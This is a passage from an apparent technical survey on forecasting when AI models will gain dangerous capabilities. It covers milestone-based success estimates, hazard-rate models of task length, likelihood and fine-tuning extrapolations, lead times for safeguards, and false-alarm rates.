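If an agent fails every run at some milestone, its estimated rate there is zero, and so is the product. Phuong and colleagues then turned to human help. In expert best-of-N, the evaluator samples N possible actions each time the agent has to act and sorts them from most to least probable. An expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action on the list, the estimate of the agent's success rate is multiplied by

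1/(i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list these factors add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. Phuong and colleagues used this distribution to measure the expert's help as information, and counted a choice of the i-th action as log2(i(i + 1)) bits.

The estimate is biased low because even a step the agent always gets right halves it. After ten such steps, an agent that never fails would have an estimated success rate of 0.1%. In the "double then double" task, the agent only had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, over eight milestones, and it succeeded 96% of the time. The expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, or about (1/2)^8.

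Over the ten tasks, the estimates averaged 3%, while the outcome-based success rates averaged 58%, and the estimates had little relationship with the true rates. Højmark and colleagues had left out runs that failed even with the expert's help, which should have raised the estimates. They also argue that no formula could convert the expert's help into a success rate. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it needed as many bits of help as a hard one, with hardly any change in its success rate.

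A better factor would be the share of sampled actions that make progress, so if eight of 16 would help, the factor is 1/2. But the expert would then have to judge every action at every step, and the estimate would still depend on the expert recognising unfamiliar approaches that work.

### Subtasks that succeed or fail together

The chance of completing two subtasks is the chance of completing the first times the chance of completing the second given that the first is complete. This holds even if the subtasks are not independent. Independence matters when the evaluator measures the second rate from a state that the agent did not reach by itself.

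*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single hidden condition decides whether an agent passes both of a task's milestones or fails both. Suppose the condition is whether a target's network runs software the agent knows how to attack, which is true of 10% of targets. If an evaluator tests the milestones separately, each on a fresh set of targets, both success rates will be 10% and their product 1%, but the agent will complete the whole task against 10% of targets. With five such milestones, the product would be 0.001% and the true rate still 10%. If the evaluator instead tested the second milestone by continuing from saved runs that had passed the first, against the same targets, the second success rate would be 100% and the product would be the correct 10%.

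The same hidden cause can make a forecast of success over many attempts too high. If an agent had an independent 10% chance on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time. If success instead depends entirely on the target's software, 20 attempts against one target still have only a 10% chance of any success.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested whether multiplying the success rates of subtasks predicts the success rate of the whole chain. They had 19 models carry out service tasks by sending requests to simulated web services, first as separate subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the product matched the actual rate, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41%, but the actual rate was 74%.

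The study suggests two reasons for the gap. A model that completes the early subtasks in an environment tends to complete the later ones too, so its failures cluster together. The grading also checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Successful runs through 20 subtasks used a median of 14 requests and other actions, so the agents were not doing every subtask separately. The study does not show how much of the gap each reason explains. The 74% excludes two of the eleven environments, in which no model completed the full chain. Including them lowers the rate to 61%.

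Multiplication can also be too optimistic. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a task four times as long as four short ones in a row predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model completed only 22%. A likely reason is that the later parts of long tasks are harder, either in themselves or because of what the agent did earlier. The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors that persist once an agent has made them, but this is not convincing, because the calculation already assumes that a single failure ruins the task. If successes tended to occur together, the result would be above the prediction, as it was on the chains of 20.

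### Errors, recovery and retries

The milestone method also treats a failure at any subtask as the end of the run, but a capable agent may notice a mistake and go back. Retries make a large difference when there are several subtasks. If model C, which has a 60% success rate on each subtask, could try each one twice, it would pass each one 84% of the time and the whole task 42% of the time instead of 8%. With three tries, it would pass the whole task 72% of the time.

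Agents have not been very good at recovering from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In tasks using ordinary computer programs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The agents seldom corrected their first mistake, and in 84% of failed runs the last step looked correct on its own. Some of the difference may arise because hard tasks produce many wrong steps, whether or not one error causes the next. If later models recover better, a forecast that assumes no recovery will be too low even if it predicts every subtask rate correctly.

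#### What a failed attempt erases

Someone trying to cause harm can also start again after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what evaluators can conclude about a long series of attempts from a test with no successes. In their example, a task has four milestones and the agent has failed all ten test runs at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. An attempt here means one try at a single milestone.

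The forecast depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone would fail all 40 test runs 2.5% of the time, so the evaluator cannot rule out success rates up to 8.8%. Such an agent has a 0.088^4, or about 0.006%, chance of passing all four milestones in a row. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact calculation raised the limit to 185.

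If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, however many times it fails in between. The same test results then support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. At 169 attempts, an agent with an 8.8% success rate at each milestone would be almost certain to finish. A real attack could follow either pattern. A hacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, but loses access if the target notices and resets every account.

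In tests by Phuong and colleagues, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". The researchers reported a success probability below 1 in 2,700 for one complete run. That figure does not apply to a user who makes hundreds of attempts and saves the progress from each.

Ruling out success over many attempts can also be impractical. To show that an agent making a million attempts has at most a 0.01% chance of completing four milestones, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. These calculations assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and that its success rate in real use never exceeds its success rate in testing. An agent that learned from its failed attempts would break the second assumption, and the test runs would not reveal this.

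### Constant failure rates on long tasks

Many long tasks have no agreed milestones, but forecasters can use task length instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates time horizons. Like AISI's, these are measured in human working time, but they are mainly for a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, as if the task were a long row of equal subtasks, all of which it must pass. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

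P(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This formula lets a forecaster calculate the time horizon at any success rate from the half-life. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. The early data fitted these predictions only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and across METR's models the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

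Hamilton (2026) carried one out with a more flexible formula,

P(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the failure rate was probably not constant.

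The choice of κ hardly matters near the 50% horizon but matters a lot on either side of it.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Success rate if κ is 1 | Success rate if κ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Sixteen times | 0.002% | 3% |

The last two rows matter most for early warning because they cover tasks that an agent usually fails. A forecaster who assumed a constant failure rate would be far too confident that an agent could not do a task sixteen times its horizon. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right, even among curves with a falling failure rate. METR's S-shaped curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times longer on METR's curve.

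#### Whether the failure rate really falls

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we cannot infer from these curves how the failure rate changes within a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and mixing them can make a constant rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks of each length and nine hours on the other half. It will complete 71% of one-hour tasks. A constant rate fitted to that figure would predict 7% for eight-hour tasks, but the agent will complete 27%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

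Running the agent twice on each task helps show whether its failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed, because the agent works for two hours at the same failure rate either way. If the rate falls during a task, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the one long run, because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice.

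Zhao applied this idea to two sets of METR's public data and found no clear evidence that the failure rate falls for any model. In the older set, the results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer set, they suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. These tests assume that the two runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data. A rising rate could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

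Experiments with a known number of steps can measure task length without relying on human time. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine older models artificial tasks of different lengths. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. A constant failure rate based on the eight-link result would have predicted 76% success with 16.

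The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption and not an established law. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general formula,

P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ1) × (1 − λ2) × … × (1 − λN),

where each λ is the chance of a first failure at that step, given that none has happened yet. A constant rate is the case in which every λ is the same. An agent with a 1% chance of failure at each step would fall below a 50% success rate at 69 steps. To use the general version, a forecaster needs to measure how λ changes in states that the agent has reached by itself, which is the same difficulty as with milestones.

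### Step probabilities in risk models

Risk analysts also multiply step probabilities to estimate how much harm AI could cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide a scenario such as a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. They first estimate these values for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how much they would change if a model reached a certain score on a benchmark such as Cybench. Each estimate is a range, and repeated draws from these ranges produce a range for the total harm.

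As with milestones, small changes at each step compound. If 1,000 attempted attacks a year each require five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success, about 31 attacks will succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, about 78 will. Errors in the step probabilities compound too, so overestimating each of the five by a fifth makes the forecast about 2.5 times too high.

Murray and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining probabilities often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence. An attacker's skill, for example, affects the chance of success at every step. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts at a five-step attack come from skilled groups, which succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the rest come from unskilled ones, which succeed 40% of the time. The average success rate is 45% per step, and raising it to the fifth power gives a forecast of 18 successful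 attacks. The true expected number is 68, including 59 by skilled groups. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by building separate scenarios for different kinds of attackers, targets and methods. Within each scenario, the experts still need to estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who have completed the earlier ones.

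## How much warning the likelihood trends gave

A smooth trend is a warning only if someone uses it to forecast success early enough for developers to respond. Many papers report that the likelihood of the correct answer was rising while accuracy stayed flat, but the researchers usually noticed this by going back to old models after newer ones had succeeded. A trend that is obvious in hindsight may not have been enough to predict when models would succeed, and it may have looked the same on tasks that models never learned.

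A forecast's lead time is the compute or calendar time between a justified forecast of success and the first observed success. A forecast is justified if it followed a stated method, so a lucky guess doesn't count. If an evaluator forecasts in January that a model will complete some task by the end of the year, and one first does so in October, the lead time is nine months. If existing models already complete the task 5% of the time, a correct forecast that the next one will reach 40% may be useful, but it gives no warning of the first success.

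### Likelihood and accuracy on BIG-Bench

The best-known hindsight evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who found that the loss on correct answers was already improving among models whose scores were flat. The BIG-Bench project had reached the same conclusion earlier. Wei and colleagues used six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models scored close to chance when trained with up to about 10^22 operations. In three of the tasks the model wrote its own answer, for example by unscrambling a word, and in the other three it chose from a list.

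These trends would have been hard to turn into a forecast. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss started to improve faster at about the point where the scores began to rise sharply. A forecaster who extended the slower, earlier trend would have expected success later than it came.

On the multiple-choice tasks, the wrong options gained probability along with the correct one, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes a similar pattern in six other sudden BIG-Bench improvements. For models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and wrong options began to widen when perplexity on general text fell below 8, and accuracy rose sharply at the same point. The likelihood of the correct option therefore rose early but gave little indication of when the model would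 succeed. The gap between the options was a better guide, but it widened too late to give warning.

Wei and colleagues note that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which can lower the loss even if the models are no better at the tasks. This may explain part of the early improvement. Du and colleagues made a similar argument about the Brier score.

The six tasks are also a biased sample, because Wei and colleagues chose them because they showed emergence. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still failed at dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks, and the survey does not report the loss on those. If the loss was improving on them too, a warning based on it would have wrongly signaled coming success on many tasks that models were far from solving.

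BIG-Bench's own measure of sudden improvement has a related problem. Zhao and colleagues give the formula, which the project calls breakthroughness:

B = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring models).

B is negative if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does. Suppose that four models of increasing size score 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% on one task and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on another. B is 3 for both tasks. If a fifth, larger model then scores 60% on the first task and 50% on the second, B becomes 59 for the first and 4 for the second. The formula can therefore identify a sudden rise only after it has happened.

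The compute at which a task emerges also varies between developers. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, although both were trained with more compute. A forecaster with only the LaMDA and GPT-3 results might reasonably have thought that success needed a larger model than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible causes of PaLM's advantage.

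### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval before the training run ended, using only information available before it began. The formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = α/C^k,

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems more influence than they have on an ordinary score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%.

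OpenAI sorted the problems it kept into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It describes its prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and its predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It shows a chart for only one group and gives no error figures.

OpenAI recorded its thousandfold extrapolation in advance, which is rare and impressive. But the forecast covered only problems that every model in the fit had already solved, so it gave no warning of a first success. Such a warning would have mattered for the 15 hardest problems, which OpenAI left out.

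The forecast also covered only a small part of what changed. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th, and OpenAI does not report predicting that jump. OpenAI also cites Hindsight Neglect, an inverse scaling task on which accuracy fell as models got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend, as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field".

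### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast success on tasks where every available model scored at chance. A model that fails a task when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of that task, and with more examples, weaker models begin to succeed. The researchers measured how capable a model had to be to succeed at each number of examples, then extrapolated to a model fine-tuned on almost none.

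They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss, L, and described each curve as a flat line that bends upwards:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score on the flat part, A is the slope after the bend and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c.

The researchers fitted all the constants together. They forecast what a larger model would do without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt and calculating E.

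The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the threshold where success actually began. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. When the fit included all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, every forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, the researchers' standard for a successful forecast.

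The researchers then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast could work. On MMLU, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The forecasts failed with weaker models, and some were too far off to fit on the researchers' charts.

The factors may overstate how much warning a forecaster could have relied on. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the researchers counted the lead from the earlier success. They attribute the narrow miss to noise, but someone without the larger models' results could not have known which forecast to trust. Three of the GSM8K checkpoints were also slightly past the threshold, though they scored under 3%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

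An error of 0.1 nats can also be large compared with the lead. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that 0.15 nats separated Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from a version with 325 billion parameters, or 4.6 times as many. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in size. The OpenLLaMA models were smaller, so the same error probably corresponded to a smaller increase, but it could still have erased much of a lead of 1.9 or 2.3 times.

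In the Llama 2 experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast a success that nobody had seen. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of APPS, a hard set of programming problems. The researchers predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the prediction. The other forecasts were about models that already existed, and the researchers did not register them in advance.

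Using the method on a dangerous capability would require correct examples to train on, and these experiments often used several hundred. It would also produce a small model trained to do the dangerous task. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well on agent tasks, which combine many skills, and say they do not know why it moves the threshold.

### The forecasts compared

The table lists these forecasts alongside others from earlier sections. "No" in the registration column means the study reports no forecast published or registered before the result.

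| Study | Signal | Models fitted | Target | Extrapolation factor | Error | Registered in advance | Fitted models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass rate | Up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute | GPT-4 on most of HumanEval | 1,000 | No figure; too high on the easiest problems | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Pass rate from repeated sampling | Six models per series | 2.4 billion parameters | 2.5 | Up to 19% of the pass rate | No | Yes, at very low rates |
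| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | Six models | 6.9 billion parameters | 24 | 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate | No | Yes |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Answer likelihood | 16 models | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 80 and 200 | About 4 points | No | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Answer likelihood | Small models and Llama 2 | 405 billion parameters | 3,800 | Slightly too low | No | Yes |
| Ruan and colleagues | Other benchmark scores | 47 models | 30 stronger models | 10 for the largest Llama 2 | Lower than forecasts from compute | Formulas only | Some |
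| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date and Elo rating | Existing models and systems | Best coding systems a year later | One year | 5 points too high | Yes | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | Readings of expert solutions | Checkpoints to step 80,000 | Step 1.4 million of the same run | 18 | 2.4 points | No | Yes |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Accuracy with hints | Up to 10^20 operations | 10^23 operations | 1,000 | 3 points, or 10 with fewer runs | No | Only with hints |
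| Snell and colleagues | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Checkpoints with 3 billion parameters | 7 and 13 billion parameters | 1.9 to 4.3 | Under 0.1 nats | No | Only after fine-tuning |
| Howe | Component inside the model | 30 two-layer models | Jumps in 20 new runs | 1.2, in training steps | 19 of 20 inside the forecast range | Yes | No |

In eight of the eleven studies, at least some of the fitted models could already do the task. Their long extrapolations are evidence that a success rate can be forecast once it has begun to rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated a thousandfold from models that almost always failed without help, but they tested how well the largest model would score, not when the first success would come. Snell and colleagues measured the timing of the first success directly, for four tests and one family of models. Only Howe both published the rule in advance and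 applied it before the ability appeared, and those models were tiny.

No study in the table used the likelihood of an answer, by itself, to predict a first success before it happened.

### From compute to calendar time

If the compute used to train the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. An extrapolation factor of M therefore corresponds to

t = ln(M)/ln(g).

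Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at about 5 for frontier language models since 2020. Developers also get more from the same compute over time. Another Epoch AI analysis uses an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, with a range of two to six. If this counts as extra compute, g becomes about 15. The table shows the lead under each assumption.

| Forecast | M | Time if g is 5 | Time if g is 15 |
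|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning | 1.9 | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |
| CoLA, fine-tuning | 2.3 | 6.2 months | 3.7 months |
| GSM8K, fine-tuning | 3.9 | 10 months | 6.0 months |
| MMLU, fine-tuning | 4.3 | 11 months | 6.5 months |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

These times assume that the models in the fit were the largest in existence, but OpenAI trained its models as small versions of GPT-4. It registered its predictions before the GPT-4 run finished, so the actual warning was closer to the length of a training run than to four years. A developer can always get a large extrapolation factor by fitting very small models, but that alone does not make the forecast earlier.

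Frontier developers also increase compute in steps. If a developer's next model uses ten times the compute of its last, a method that works only up to 4.3 times the last model's compute may give no warning of a success that the next model will achieve. The forecaster would have to train a model of intermediate size or wait for checkpoints from the large run.

Steps pass at a roughly steady rate within a single run, so extrapolating by a given factor covers much less time than it does across frontier models. If OLMo 3's 1.4 million steps took 90 days, the run would reach step 80,000, where Patel and colleagues' fit ended, at about day 5, leaving 85 days. Frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, would take 1.8 years to grow by the same factor of 18.

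Longer runs give more time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and may reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. In a nine-month run, the same checkpoint would come at about day 15. But once a run is under way, the developer has already committed most of the money and may be reluctant to stop.

### Lead times at the current pace

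The compute conversion leaves out training after pretraining, which has become a large source of progress. The length of tasks that models can complete is a broader measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the 50% time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) earlier reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At the newer pace, the time horizon grows about eightfold in 11 months, the longest lead in Snell and colleagues' experiments, and by about 70% in the 85 days left in a 90-day run. At the older pace, it would grow about threefold in 11 months.

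Some evidence suggests that the trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's chart in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would shift the date when models reach a given task length by about four months, which is as long as some of the leads in the table above.

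A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend in human time could get the date wrong wherever the relationship between human time and difficulty changes.

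Progress may also speed up after a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. An 11-month lead that assumed the earlier rate would shrink to five and a half months if the rate doubled, and to under four if it tripled. Outside forecasters cannot easily work out which multiple to use, because Anthropic had most of the evidence METR found most informative removed from the published assessment.

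#### How much time safeguards need

The lead time has to be long enough to make the forecast, run further tests and put safeguards in place. In an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could complete in around a month. Safeguards could include securing the model against theft or building filters for dangerous requests, and the time these take depends on what a developer already has.

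If safeguards take six months after a month of testing, the forecast has to come seven months ahead. That requires an extrapolation factor of 2.6 if g is 5, or 4.9 if g is 15. Snell and colleagues' leads on GSM8K and MMLU are long enough if g is 5, but none of the four is long enough if g is 15. If safeguards took a year, the factors would be 5.7 and 19, both larger than any of the four leads.

METR's protocol also recommends adjusting a model's score to leave a safety margin for the further scaling a developer plans. As a very conservative limit, it proposes that if a model's horizon is below one hour, training an improved version with up to four times the effective compute is unlikely to pose substantial risk. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the one-hour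 limit no longer gives them any margin. Someone would have to set a new limit and show how scores above an hour relate to danger.

### False alarms and missed alarms

An evaluator has to know both how often a method misses and how often it raises false alarms, because a miss can leave a dangerous model without safeguards and a false alarm can delay a harmless one. If false alarms are common, developers will stop responding to warnings. A low miss rate is not enough, since a method that warns about every task would never miss anything but would be useless.

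Most of the evidence concerns only missed alarms. The probability of the correct option stayed flat on the exams Du and colleagues studied, so its trend would have given no warning. Snell and colleagues' forecasts failed outside a fairly short range. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for coding agents with ordinary tools was at least 16 months late, though their forecast for the best systems did well.

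Extrapolating a trend in task length can fail in the same way. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the leading model in January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, although the 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours doesn't show that the forecast was right, even though it is close to 24, because it comes from harder tasks.

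To count false alarms, researchers need cases where the model never succeeded. Snell and colleagues tested only tasks that larger models learned, and van Adrichem and colleagues' main results left out model families that never succeeded without help. Howe included models that could not learn the ability, and needed a stricter rule to avoid false alarms on a language designed to cause them.

Even a fairly accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings if successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator watches 100 dangerous tasks, of which the next model will learn ten. If the alarm goes off for eight of the ten and for 10% of the other 90, it will produce 17 alarms, nine of them false. If the next model will learn only one of the tasks, there will be about ten false alarms and at most one true one. The evaluator could follow up each alarm with a more expensive test, but would have to finish it within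 the lead time.

Researchers could estimate both rates from old models. They could take the BIG-Bench tasks that no model had solved in 2022, measure the likelihood trends in models from that time, write down a forecast for each task and check it against later models. However, later models may have been trained on the questions. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its reported results.
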